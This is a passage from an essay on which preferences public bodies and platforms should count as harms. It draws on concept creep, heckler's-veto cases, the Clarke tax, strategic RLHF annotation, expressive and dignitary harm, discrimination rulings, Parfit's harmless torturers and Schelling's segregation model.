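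Losing the threshold is more damaging. The landlord who despises the night market's shoppers could say that they will lower the value of her house, and she might be right. If the test required only a setback, her wish would count. Feinberg's definition would still exclude it unless she had a right to have her house keep its value. It is therefore harder to meet the requirement of a wrong than the requirement of a loss by changing one's argument, although people can learn to claim new rights too.

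In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described a similar change in his own field, which he called concept creep. He argued that psychologists had gradually widened six concepts connected with harm: abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction, mental disorder and prejudice. He said they had extended these concepts to milder cases and to new kinds of cases, as when "abuse" came to include emotional neglect.

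Later tests give this idea mixed support. In 2023 Naomi Baes, Haslam and two colleagues studied more than 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles published between 1970 and 2017. They found that writers had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts, as Haslam's theory predicts. In the same year, Yu Xiao, Baes, Haslam and another colleague looked for the same change in "anxiety" and "depression" in more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and 500 million words of general American text. The words around both terms had become more severe in both collections, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

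These studies measure how writers use words, not how anyone decides a case. A 2018 experiment by David Levari and colleagues comes closer to what officials do. They showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. People who judged whether faces looked threatening or whether research proposals were unethical shifted in the same way.

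If judgments of harm behave like this, a filter that discouraged the worst proposals could lead officials to start excluding milder ones, without anyone changing the rule or noticing that its use had changed. Some widening is justified. Courts and psychologists once overlooked a great deal of cruelty within families, and they were right to start calling it abuse. But that is a reason to change the rule openly, so that people can argue about it, rather than let its meaning drift.

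### From central cases to a rule for thousands

Agreement on central cases helps a lot when decisions are few and each one gets careful attention. A court hears both sides of a dispute, explains its ruling and can be corrected on appeal. Over time, its rulings turn some disputed cases into settled ones.

Suppose instead that a city receives 100,000 objections to its plans each year, and that for 95% of them everyone would agree on whether the objection rests on harm. The city would still have 5,000 disputed objections, far too many for hearings. Two officials who agreed about every clear case could decide all 5,000 differently. The disputed objections would also matter more than their number suggests, because residents and businesses usually propose things like bars, hostels and night markets, which cause real losses that people may or may not consider wrongful. They seldom propose things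 that everyone recognizes as harmful, such as dumping waste in the water supply.

The city would probably issue guidelines. It might decide that noise above a certain level after 11 p.m. is a harm and that a fall in house prices is not. Such guidelines are easy to apply, let outsiders check the results, and would slow the kind of drift that Levari and colleagues observed. But agreement on central cases does not determine where the limit on noise should be or whether house prices should count, so whoever writes the guidelines decides both.

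The city can't avoid the choice by giving officials a default rule for doubtful losses. Treating them as harmless would favor a bar over its neighbors on either reading of Mill's principle, while treating them as harms would favor the neighbors.

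## Exaggerated and cultivated offense

A city can check a noise complaint with a meter, but it has to take people's word for how offended they are, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Rules that reward offense may also lead people to feel more of it, and that is harder to correct because they are telling the truth.

### The heckler's veto

American courts have faced a similar problem in cases about speakers and hostile crowds. MTSU defines a heckler's veto as a restriction on speech that the government accepts because of how the speaker's opponents have reacted or might react. People also use the phrase for shouting a speaker down. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Heckler's Veto* explains that shouting a speaker down doesn't itself violate the First Amendment, because the government isn't silencing the speaker. The landlord's friends at the night market wanted the first kind of veto, since they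 hoped their threats would make the council close it.

*Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949) concerned a man who denounced various political and racial groups to more than 800 people in an auditorium while about a thousand protesters gathered outside. The police could not prevent several disturbances. The trial judge told the jury that speech could be a breach of the peace if it "stirs the public to anger, invites dispute", or creates unrest, and the jury convicted the speaker. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury might have convicted him on those grounds alone. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that one function of free speech is to invite dispute. The Court did not decide whether the crowd's violence could ever justify a conviction.

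Two years later, in *Feiner v. New York* (1951), the Court upheld the conviction of Irving Feiner, a college student who had spoken from a box on a Syracuse street corner to about 80 people, some of whom were growing restless. One man told the police that if they didn't take Feiner off the box, he would. The police asked Feiner three times to stop and then arrested him, and a court sentenced him to 30 days. The majority said that the state had punished him for the reaction he caused, not for what he said. It added that a hostile audience's ordinary objections do not justify silencing a speaker, but thought that Feiner had incited a riot. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, found the danger of a riot far-fetched and thought the ruling gave local police an easy way to censor speeches. According to EBSCO's *Feiner v. New York*, the Court tolerated a degree of control over speech that is no longer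 acceptable.

The third case involved a fee for parade permits. *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, recounts that a violent crowd met a civil rights march in Forsyth County, Georgia, in 1987. After paying for heavy policing at a second march, the county passed an ordinance letting an official charge up to $1,000 for a permit, depending on the expected cost of keeping order. A white supremacist group that wanted to march against the Martin Luther King holiday refused to pay a $100 fee. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by 5 votes to 4. The $100 mainly covered paperwork, but the majority objected that the ordinance gave the official no clear standards and allowed higher fees for views unpopular with "bottle throwers".

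*The Heckler's Veto Today* acknowledges that these cases leave the limits of the doctrine uncertain. The main argument against the veto, which MTSU makes, is that if hostility can suppress speech, opponents have a reason to threaten violence instead of answering the speaker.

### Reporting more than one feels

When a decision-maker adds up preferences, people can get a similar veto by exaggerating their own. Suppose a website removes a post if the offense it causes outweighs its value to readers. One post is worth 1 unit to each of 50 readers and causes 4 units of offense to each of eight others. Its value is 50 and the offense is 32, so the post stays. If each of the eight reports 10 units instead, the reported offense is 80, and the site removes the post.

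A well-known remedy is the Clarke tax, which the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971. The site adds up everyone's reports, then works out what the result would have been without each report in turn. Anyone whose report changed the result pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes everyone else. The Clarke tax can therefore charge the people who object, whereas Forsyth County wanted to charge the speaker for other people's hostility.

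Under the tax, nobody acting alone can gain by lying about their offense, whatever the others report. If the other seven report honestly, their offense totals 28, which is 22 less than the post is worth to readers. The eighth person would have to report at least 22 to get the post removed, assuming a tie is enough, and would then pay 22 to avoid a loss of 4. Someone whose real loss was 30 would gladly pay 22, but could get the same result by honestly reporting 30.

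Eight people can manipulate the method by acting together. Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Clarke Tax* notes that the method does not resist collusion. The table shows what happens if all eight report the same amount of offense when each actually feels 4 units.

| Report from each of the eight | Total against the post | Result | Tax on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | Stays | 0 |
| 6.5 | 52 | Removed | 4.5 |
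| 7 | 56 | Removed | 1 |
| 10 | 80 | Removed | 0 |

If they all exaggerate modestly, each pays more than removing the post is worth to them, but a larger exaggeration avoids the payment. If all eight report 10, any seven reports total 70, which is enough to remove the post without the eighth. No single report is decisive, so nobody pays. None of them has a reason to report honestly instead, because the post would be removed even if one of them did.

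The tax can also fall on honest people. Suppose that 480 people in the prejudiced town would each gain 1 unit if the ten left, and that each of the ten would still lose 50. Everyone reports truthfully, and the ten stay by 500 to 480. If any one of the ten were left out of the count, expulsion would win by 480 to 450, so each of them owes a tax of 30 for being allowed to stay. The tax is meant to make people report their preferences accurately, but it doesn't discount preferences that come from prejudice.

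Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, show that for public goods, which everyone shares whether or not they want them, methods that resist manipulation by groups as well as individuals amount to voting. A vote would keep the post by 50 to 8, and the eight could not change that by exaggerating, because a vote ignores how strongly people feel. For the same reason, it would also keep the post if the eight really did suffer 10 units each, just as a majority vote gave the flatmate with the bad back the wrong sofa.

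### Strategic feedback and biased flags

Annotators who compare an AI model's responses usually just pick the better one, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, but they can still misreport which one they prefer. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealized conditions, the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks responses as the Borda rule does, by how often people prefer each response to a randomly chosen alternative. An annotator who dislikes a response can therefore lower its score by picking a response they like even less over it.

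Suppose five annotators compare a joke, a plain answer and a useless answer. Three like the joke best, then the plain answer. The other two find the joke mildly offensive and like the plain answer best, but they still prefer the joke to the useless answer. If everyone is honest, annotators prefer the joke in 80% of its comparisons and the plain answer in 70%, so the joke ranks first. If the two offended annotators pretend to prefer the useless answer to the joke, the joke falls to 60% while the plain answer stays at 70% and ranks first.

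A better voting rule wouldn't fully solve this. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review methods that use neural networks to learn rules for combining preferences, and note that these rules remain subject to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if a voting rule involves no chance, has no dictator and can select any of at least three options, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Developers can train a rule to make manipulation succeed less often, but they cannot eliminate it. An and Du also describe a related problem in auctions that learn from past bids, where bidders may distort their current bids to influence future rules. Annotators could have a similar motive, because their answers affect how a model responds to future questions.

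*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to score each way the model could behave by a cautious estimate of its median value to the annotators instead of the sum of their values. Under the paper's assumptions, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as the amount of feedback grows. The paper also proves a trade-off between removing the incentive to lie and finding the behavior that serves the annotators best. The example of the post suggests why, since the median of the 58 people is a reader who values the post at 1 unit, whether the other eight feel 4 units of offense or 10. These results do not show how many annotators try to gain by lying.

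Online, people can also report content by flagging it, which is quick and usually confidential. If a site removed any post with 20 flags, eight people with three accounts each could get any post removed. Outsiders can't easily find out how often this happens. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) notes that platforms don't usually publish how much content users flag.

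The bias this paper's title describes can arise without coordination or lying. People may flag abuse more readily when it concerns their own group because they notice it sooner or feel it more. A site that caught every fake account would still receive more flags about some groups than others, for reasons unrelated to how bad the posts were.

### Learning to take offense

Simpson thinks that laws against offensive conduct can increase the amount of sincere offense. He distinguishes raw offense, an immediate and unreflective aversion, from processed offense, which develops as people dwell on what happened and judge what it meant. His example is a woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction will be roughly the same whatever the reason, but she is much more likely to remain troubled if the man exposed himself to her as an act of sexual aggression than if his clothes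 slipped on a sports field.

Raw offense may fade or turn into resentment, depending partly on what people have learned to expect from others. Simpson argues that restricting conduct by law because it is offensive encourages people to think their feelings of offense deserve special concern. They are then more likely to dwell on those feelings and end up with processed offense, even if they aren't pretending or looking for a grievance. He calls this the Backfiring Problem because Feinberg wanted to regulate offense to protect people from unwelcome demands on their attention, and regulation may increase those demands.

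One could object that laws against noise don't seem to make people more sensitive to noise. Simpson replies that loud noises and foul smells bother people in much the same way everywhere, but what offends people varies widely between cultures, so the law has more influence over offense.

Simpson's evidence is indirect, and he admits that his argument depends partly on facts nobody has settled. In a footnote he cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's summary of research on disgust by the psychologist Paul Rozin. Disgust seems to have an innate basis, but teaching does much to shape it, and societies can extend it to new objects. Simpson also draws on legal scholars who think laws change what an act means to people, as restrictions on smoking made it seem shameful. This evidence supports the claim that people can learn to take offense, but it does not show that laws against offensive conduct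 teach them to, or how strong the effect is. The drift in judgment that Levari and colleagues observed suggests another way that removing offensive material could widen people's idea of what is offensive, though nobody in that experiment learned that a law or a website would respond to their feelings.

Simpson accepts that a law might still prevent more offense than it creates. If it did not, Feinberg's own principle would not support it.

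Suppose the eight people offended by the post become a tenth more sensitive each time the site removes something else. After five removals, each of them feels about 6.4 units of offense at the original post, for a total of about 51.5, and the site removes it. Under the Clarke tax, each would owe about 4.9 units, which is less than the offense each now feels. After two more removals, their offense would be so strong that no single report would be decisive, and they would owe nothing. The tax doesn't correct for this increase because it is designed to discourage false reports, and these people really feel the offense they report.

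If the site counted only raw offense, it would treat the man who exposed himself on purpose like the one whose clothes slipped. Learned offense is also sometimes an improvement. Simpson notes that rules against sexual harassment may have strengthened the grievances of people who had previously played down what happened to them. He thinks this is good, because harassment seriously wrongs its victims. So the site has to judge the conduct people object to before it can say whether they have become oversensitive or have finally recognized a wrong.

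### Offense with good reasons

Simester and von Hirsch would make that judgment part of the test. They think the law should consider offense only if people have valid reasons for objecting beyond their dislike. In their example, a stranger's fluorescent orange tie gets on someone's nerves. The wearer has no general duty to spare other people's taste, so the irritation gives no ground for complaint. There might be a ground if the two were stuck together in a submarine for three months, or if the wearer had chosen the tie to insult the guests at an Irish society's St. Patrick's Day ball.

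They argue, in part, that punishment expresses blame, so the state should be able to say what the offender did wrong. They accuse Feinberg of risking "aesthetic majoritarianism", because his balancing test can count widespread distaste without asking what justifies it. Their main examples of wrongs are insults, which treat someone with contempt, and exhibitionism, which forces people to take part in someone else's private life. The conduct has to be insulting, not just felt as insulting, for example because the speaker intends it as grossly derogatory and others understand it that way.

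This deals with much of the problem of cultivated offense. If the post merely shows an ugly tie, the eight people's offense counts for nothing, whether they feel 4 units or 40 and whether they are sincere or not. But if the post insults them, their offense counts, and they can still exaggerate it. The site could prevent this by giving every valid complaint the same fixed weight. But whoever chose the weight would then decide the case, because with eight complaints the site would remove the post at any weight above 6.25 and keep it at any lower weight.

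Feinberg rejected a requirement that offense be reasonable because officials would then have to rule on citizens' emotions and sensibilities, which he called "dangerous and distinctly contrary to liberal principles". Simpson adds that the requirement is least helpful in the most important conflicts. When newspapers print cartoons of Muhammad, for example, the conflict arises because people disagree about whether the cartoons wrong anyone. Even with insults, he says, reasonable people disagree about how disrespectful a remark has to be before it wrongs someone.

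These objections are serious, but counting all offense creates a comparable problem by giving power to whoever is most easily offended or best organized. If a judge has to name the wrong, others can at least hold the judge to the same standard in the next case. The requirement is therefore safest when it covers a short, published list of wrongs, such as insults aimed at a particular person.

Designers of reporting systems have looked for ways to share that judgment. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) draws on legal theory to redesign online reporting. In an adversarial court, the parties present the evidence and arguments instead of leaving the investigation to the judge. On the website, the person who wrote the post could answer the eight before anyone removed it.

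The European Union's Digital Services Act instead prioritizes reports from approved organizations called trusted flaggers. They have reputations to lose, so they have less reason than anonymous users to exaggerate. But *There is literally zero funding* (2026) concludes that the system needs tailored reporting standards, better cooperation from platforms and a way to make up for the lack of extra resources. Trusted flaggers' reports concern illegal content, for which the law already determines which reasons count. If the post is offensive but legal, the website must judge the eight people's reasons itself.

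## Preferences that demean other people

People can exaggerate or cultivate their offense, so some lawyers and philosophers look instead at what an act means or how it affects someone's standing. Suppose a town library has two identical entrances, and 200 residents want the ten members of a minority to use only the left one. Each of the 200 values this at 0.5 units, for a total of 100. The ten would lose no time, money or comfort. Adding up the preferences favors the rule whether each of the ten minds it at a strength of 4 units, for a total of 40 against, or they have lived with such rules for so long that they no longer mind.

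Most people would say the rule wrongs the ten, but their material losses and feelings don't fully explain why. Dignitary and expressive harms might. A dignitary harm is a loss of standing as an equal, and an expressive harm is one that an act or policy causes because of what it means. A rule about library doors could cause both, whereas a neighbor who insults someone in private expresses contempt without changing how anyone else treats that person.

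### Being able to count on other people

In *Dignity and Defamation*, Waldron defends laws like those in Britain, Canada and Germany against publicly vilifying racial or religious groups. He uses "dignity" to mean a person's status as a member of society in good standing. Where that status is secure, people can leave home without wondering whether someone will turn them away or humiliate them. Nobody has to put up a sign saying that Muslims are welcome, because everyone takes their welcome for granted.

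Waldron compares this assurance to street lighting because it benefits each person who relies on it. But a utility company can't supply this assurance, which depends on what millions of people do, and mainly on their not undermining it. Posters and burning crosses damage it and show other bigots that they have company. Frank Collin, for example, said he wanted his march in Skokie to make anti-Semites "come out of the woodwork".

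Waldron does not want the law to protect anyone from offense. He would let it punish someone for publishing the claim that all Muslims are terrorists, but not for attacking the Prophet or the Koran, however much this distresses believers. People may also despise each other for what they have done, as many despised bankers after the financial crisis, as long as they still recognize each other's basic status.

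Waldron's argument applies better to the library doors than to the wish for them, because separate doors would weaken the minority's assurance every day and a resident's private wish for them does not. The council could prevent that harm with an output constraint that forbids separate doors however many people want them. His reasoning also supports a filter only if the ten would learn that the council had given weight to their neighbors' contempt.

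### What a policy means

Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, define an expressive harm as being treated according to a principle that expresses a negative or inappropriate attitude toward you. If your neighbors casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you suffer an expressive harm because they have shown disregard for you, and you also have to clear up the litter. You would still have to clear it up if the wind had blown the bottles out of their trash can, but you would not suffer the expressive harm.

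On this account, an interpretation of a policy has to make sense of a community's history and its other practices. The policy's meaning does not depend on what its makers feel or what most people notice. Legislators who deny black citizens the vote just to please white constituents express contempt even if none of them feels it. Anderson and Pildes argue that men's routine compliments on female colleagues' looks were insulting before people generally recognized this. The habit broke the rules of professional conduct that men followed with each other, and it fit a long history of keeping women out of responsible jobs.

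Anderson and Pildes also deny that anyone can add expressive and material harms on one scale. They argue that a decision-maker should first reject principles that express the wrong attitudes, and then promote people's interests in ways that remain acceptable. In the library case, the council would give the 200 residents' wish no weight at all. With any partial discount, the wish could still prevail if enough residents shared it or the ten minded little enough.

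Expressive harm covers more than contempt. Anderson and Pildes imagine a state that rations gasoline by letting drivers of different races fill up on different days, with equal opportunities for all. They think this would be unconstitutional even though it treats no race as inferior, because it emphasizes racial divisions without a good reason.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives a narrower account in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). She argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, meaning that it treats them as having less moral worth than others. Demeaning someone requires power or status as well as disrespect, so an employee who spits at the boss insults the boss but usually can't lower the boss's standing. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its history and context, not on the actor's intentions or the other person's feelings. On her account,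 sending a despised minority through the left door would demean them, but sending people with surnames from A to M through it would not.

The legal theorist Matthew Adler criticized expressive theories of law that are based on linguistic meaning. Anderson and Pildes replied that they meant something different by expression, and Adler agreed that they and he had "failed to join issue". His objections therefore do not settle whether a council can identify the attitudes behind a policy reliably enough to exclude preferences on that basis.

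### How courts have discounted prejudice

*Palmore v. Sidoti* began after a white couple in Florida divorced and the mother, Linda Sidoti, won custody of their three-year-old daughter. She later married Clarence Palmore, a black man, and her former husband asked for custody. The judge found nothing wrong with either household, and he said that the father's resentment of the mother's "black partner" was not a sufficient reason to move the girl (McClain, 2020). But he gave the father custody because he thought other children would inevitably stigmatize her when she reached school age.

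The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. It accepted that living with a stepfather of another race might expose the girl to extra pressures. But it held that neither private biases nor the injuries they might cause could justify taking her from her mother.

This goes further than ignoring bigots' preferences. The judge had counted the girl's interest in not suffering from her future classmates' prejudice, not their prejudice as something to satisfy. There is nothing objectionable about that interest, but the Court excluded it because otherwise prejudice could still have determined who raised her. If the stigma had been severe, applying the principle would have harmed the girl. According to McClain, her mother's lawyer told the Court that there was no evidence of any ill effect, which made the principle easier to apply here than it might be elsewhere.

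After the ruling, the father could still resent the marriage, the neighbors could still disapprove of it, and Florida's courts could still compare how well each parent looked after the child. But the Supreme Court did not order the child's return to her mother. Her father had taken her to Texas, and a Florida appeals court later declined to disrupt her life again. Her mother never regained custody, so excluding the prejudice from the decision did not undo its earlier effects.

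The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered customers' preferences in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971). Pan Am had refused to hire Celio Diaz as a flight attendant because it hired only women for the job. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed employers to restrict a job to one sex only if this was "reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of the business. The trial court sided with the airline. It found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and it accepted a psychiatrist's testimony that women better met passengers' psychological needs.

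The appeals court reversed. It said an airline's main function is to carry people safely, and nobody had suggested that male stewards would endanger that. Pan Am already employed 283 of them on foreign flights. The judges also thought it would make no sense to let customers' prejudices justify discrimination when the law was largely meant to overcome those prejudices. Customers' preferences could count only if the airline could not otherwise perform its main function. Passengers could still prefer women, and Pan Am could still look for courteous and reassuring staff, but it had to judge each man on his own abilities.

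*Diaz* is an imperfect model for a rule about demeaning preferences. Diaz lost a chance at a job, which is an ordinary material loss, and a passenger can prefer a stewardess without thinking that men are inferior. The policy may have been more demeaning to the stewardesses. The *Los Angeles Times* article *'Male stewardess' just didn't fly* reports that airlines trained them to seem part "siren" and part potential wife.

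A federal court later applied the same test to Southwest Airlines, which had built its marketing around "love". LexPlug's *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines Co* reports that the court considered this image tangential to the business of flying people safely. The court accepted that customers' preferences might justify hiring only one sex for authenticity in acting. That exception is sensible, but judges must still decide what a business is really selling.

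### Disputed meanings and ordinary beliefs

People can agree about a policy's effects and still disagree about what it means. In the 1990s the Supreme Court struck down some oddly shaped electoral districts that states had drawn with race in mind. Anderson and Pildes explain that the Court saw such districts as sending the message that political identity is mainly racial. Defenders tried to prove that the districts caused none of the damage the Court had earlier suggested, but the Court did not treat this evidence as relevant. Anderson and Pildes think the Court might rule differently if advocates persuaded it that the districts brought people together. A test of meaning can therefore be used against measures intended to help a minority, and evidence about their effects may not settle the matter.

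Anderson and Pildes could reply that some interpretations fit a society's history much better than others. This reply is convincing for the library doors, where anyone who knows about racial segregation would understand the rule. It helps less with a new policy without such a history, where the council would have to decide whose interpretation to adopt.

A broad test could also exclude many ordinary moral and religious preferences. Suppose a resident wants the town to hire only men as firefighters because her religion assigns men and women different roles. Her wish might still count under Baker's rule, which excludes external preferences that deny people's equal worth. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who points out that people can believe some roles are immoral for women without believing that women have less moral worth. But Hellman's test might exclude the wish even if the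 resident sincerely believes in equality, because people have often used such beliefs about women's roles to keep women out of good jobs.

Waldron would restrict only attacks on principles that a society has settled, such as basic racial equality. He discusses Hugh Owens, a Canadian who in 1997 advertised a bumper sticker with biblical citations against homosexuality. A board of inquiry ordered Owens and the newspaper to pay $1,500 to three gay men who had complained. An appeals court later reversed the order, partly because Canada was then still debating how the law should treat sexual identity. Waldron approves of distinguishing settled debates from ongoing ones.

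A council that used this distinction would protect most contested religious views, but someone would have to decide when a debate is over. Waldron admits that the claim is delicate and says he would not want it used by someone who thought the debate about socialism was finished. The distinction also gives minorities the least protection where they most need it. In Williams's town, nearly everyone despises the minority, so the minority's equality is hardly a settled principle there. The council would have to rely on the settled principles of the wider country, or on a constitution.

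### Does exclusion insult the people it excludes?

If counting a preference can be insulting, ignoring one might also insult a different group. Dworkin argued that a majority may impose a decision on people only if those people have had a fair chance to express their opinions, including their prejudices. He therefore thought that banning hate speech would weaken the justification for enforcing anti-discrimination laws against the people the ban silenced.

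Waldron replies that Britain has both kinds of law, and nobody thinks its police should ignore a racist assault because the law barred the attackers from publishing racist leaflets. Dworkin told him that Britain was entitled, on balance, to enforce its anti-discrimination laws, but censorship left a "deficit in legitimacy". Waldron thinks the deficit is tiny if a ban covers only vicious abuse. Australian law, for instance, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith in a genuine public debate.

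Unlike these laws, a filter silences nobody, so the 200 residents could still argue for separate library doors and vote against councillors who disagreed. Dworkin wanted bigots to be free to speak but gave their external preferences no weight in a utilitarian argument. But a filter would exclude the residents' wish even if each of them put it in a polite letter, so Waldron's defense of laws that leave room for moderate expression can't simply be extended to filters.

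Baker argued that respect for people's autonomy requires letting them express their values, even hateful ones. Waldron answers that actions express values too, yet the law restricts harmful actions. Baker therefore has to assume that words do less damage than harmful actions, which an appeal to autonomy can't show. Baker's argument also has little force against a council that lets people express hateful values and only declines to act on them.

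The council also still counts a person's other preferences when it excludes one. The 200 residents keep a full say about the library's opening hours, and the council would likewise ignore the ten if they wanted the 200 to use a separate door. This seems a good answer as long as the council excludes only a narrow category of preferences. If it ignored most of what a religious community wanted on schools, marriage and public holidays, members of that community could reasonably conclude that the council did not regard them as equals, even if it sincerely said it did.

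### What demeaning messages do

Waldron relies on what a judge and a historian observed, and he offers no measurements of lost assurance. He says he will not try to show that hate speech laws reduce discrimination or violence.

In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), which Waldron quotes, Canada's chief justice, Brian Dickson, wrote that hate propaganda severely damages its targets' sense of self-worth and acceptance. He thought they might respond by avoiding people outside their group or by trying to blend in with the majority. The historian William Peirce Randel wrote in 1965 that people in many parts of the United States still talked "in subdued voices" about a cross burned nearby years earlier. He explained that a burning cross suggests that some of one's neighbors belong to the Ku Klux Klan.

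These accounts make the harm plausible, but they do not show how common or severe it is. Dickson described how targets may respond, but not how many do. A burning cross is also a threat, so fear of violence could explain the subdued voices even if the targets lost no standing. Dworkin doubted some claims about the effects of hate speech. Predictions about the effects of prejudice can also be wrong. The trial judge in *Palmore* thought stigma was inevitable, but McClain describes a brief in which Leigh Earls, who was white, told the Supreme Court that growing up with her white mother and black stepfather had been good for her. One person's experience does not show how most such children fare, but it counts against calling the harm inevitable.

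Anderson and Pildes mention a different kind of evidence that people care what a policy expresses. They say that in land reforms, even token compensation seems to make wealthy landowners more willing to accept redistribution, because it acknowledges their loss. This suggests that people respond to recognition as well as money, but it does not measure how a policy affects the people it demeans.

If demeaning messages make people ill or encourage others to attack them, an ordinary harm test already gives a council grounds to act. The concept of dignitary harm extends that test to the loss of equal standing. People need their neighbors to treat them as equals to work, travel and take part in public life, so losing that standing sets back an interest even before anyone loses a job. The loss also wrongs them, so it meets Feinberg's definition of harm. The council could look for evidence of the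 loss, such as people avoiding the library or officials treating them differently elsewhere.

Anderson and Pildes think that a state can act wrongly by expressing the wrong attitude, even if nobody is worse off. A purely expressive test based on this view would replace the harm test for some preferences but could not for all, since the builder who wants to dump his waste by the night market need not think his neighbors inferior. The council has good reason to apply the expressive test to its own official distinctions between people, such as separate doors, because it can read a proposed rule. To apply the test to every resident's preferences, it would have to interpret thousands of beliefs, many of which the residents would describe differently.

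## Harm from many individually harmless preferences

A council could interpret every resident's preference correctly and still overlook a harm that none of the preferences would cause alone. Feinberg called this accumulative harm. *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan 1995) explains it as harm that many people's actions cause together, though no single person's action is enough to cause it. For example, the exhaust from many cars can make the air unhealthy even though one car doesn't emit enough to hurt anybody.

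Suppose the air in a valley becomes unhealthy when more than 6,000 cars use its roads in a day, and 8,000 people want to drive. If the council considers each driver separately, it will find that satisfying that person's preference harms no one, because the air would be just as unhealthy with 7,999 cars. The exclusion reading of Mill's principle therefore drops none of the drivers' preferences. The admission reading wrongly ignores the objection of a resident with asthma, because it lets her object to someone's driving only if stopping that person would prevent harm, and stopping any one driver would not. Her objection counts only if the council considers the drivers together.

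A rights test may not help either. Kernohan thinks rights can justify controls on pollution from a single source. But he argues that the theories of rights proposed by Hart, Lyons and Raz cannot justify protection when many people each add a little to pollution that everyone shares.

### The harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined 1,000 torturers with 1,000 victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would have noticed if he had stayed at home.

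Parfit thought each torturer still acts just as wrongly as he used to, and considered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse imperceptibly, because people can mind a pain slightly more without realizing it. If so, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the suffering of 1,000 people, and the total equals what he once inflicted on one person. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

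Parfit believed in imperceptible harms but preferred to explain why acts with tiny effects are wrong by the harm they do together. Many people think a lone torturer does nothing wrong if he presses the button once while the victims are already in pain from natural causes, but his act would be wrong under the explanation based on tiny harms. Vance (2025), who doubts that imperceptible harms exist, quotes a later unpublished piece in which Parfit wrote that it may be hard to see one's own imperceptible pollution as seriously wrong, and that it may help to remember that one belongs to a group doing great harm.

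An essay in The New York Times (2018) compared social media users to Parfit's torturers. One mocking comment may hardly bother its target, but several hundred can be crushing. A website that judged each comment separately might find no reason to remove any of them.

### Does one more contribution matter?

Consequentialists judge an act by whether the results would have been better without it, so they seem unable to condemn the torturers. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that they can. He starts with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is the same as if each purchase caused one chicken to suffer.

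The torturers are a harder case because no single press of the button seems to trigger anything. Kagan replies that the case as described is impossible. A victim asked "Are you in pain?" would say no before anyone had pressed a button and yes after 1,000 presses. If every state felt exactly like the one before it, the answer would never change. So at least one press must change how the victim feels, even if the change is so slight that the victim would report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

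In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) describes Julia Nefsky as the most prominent opponent of this argument. Nefsky thinks any thresholds are too vague for one press to take a victim across. Kagan's reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing them all does. Nefsky replies that we have to confront this paradox and cannot use it to refute her description of the case. Venkatesh also cites Zach Barnett's worry that Nefsky's view leads to its own paradoxes, and Mark Budolfson's point that people are often fairly sure their act will not trigger a threshold.

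Kagan seems right that the victim's answers must change at some point. But his argument gives a torturer little reason to stop if the torturer knows that this press won't change them.

Parfit's appeal to sets of acts is also incomplete. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act belongs to the set that causes the harm if it makes no difference to that harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz would include everyone who intends to do their part in a joint project. That covers the torturers but not the drivers, who are only trying to get to work. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that appealing to participation can't solve the problem without an account of how one person's contribution can influence the outcome. She thinks such an account is possible, because an act can help bring about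 a change without being decisive.

The council doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle what one torturer should do. A council that approves 1,000 requests is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned the same switch 1,000 times. It can't excuse the result by saying that no single approval made a difference, because it gave all the approvals. It therefore has to consider the preferences together, but this doesn't tell it which ones to leave out, because dropping any one driver's preference would still leave the air unhealthy.

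### Mild preferences and divided neighborhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, showed how people with fairly mild preferences about their neighbors can end up segregated. In one version of his model, 35 stars and 35 zeros stand in a row in random order. Each symbol represents a person whose neighbors are the four nearest people on either side. Everyone wants at least half of these eight neighbors to be of their own kind, and anyone dissatisfied moves to a place where that is true. Each move changes other people's neighborhoods, and they may then want to move as well.

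Hayes (2013) reports that families following this kind of rule form enclaves where about 80% of their neighbors are of the same race, even though they would be happy with an even mix.

The preferences don't require it either. If the 70 people lived around a ring road, with stars and zeros alternating, each would have four similar neighbors out of eight, and everyone would be content. A council could therefore satisfy everyone with a mixed street if it assigned all the homes at once, but it might divide the town if it approved each request to move as it came in.

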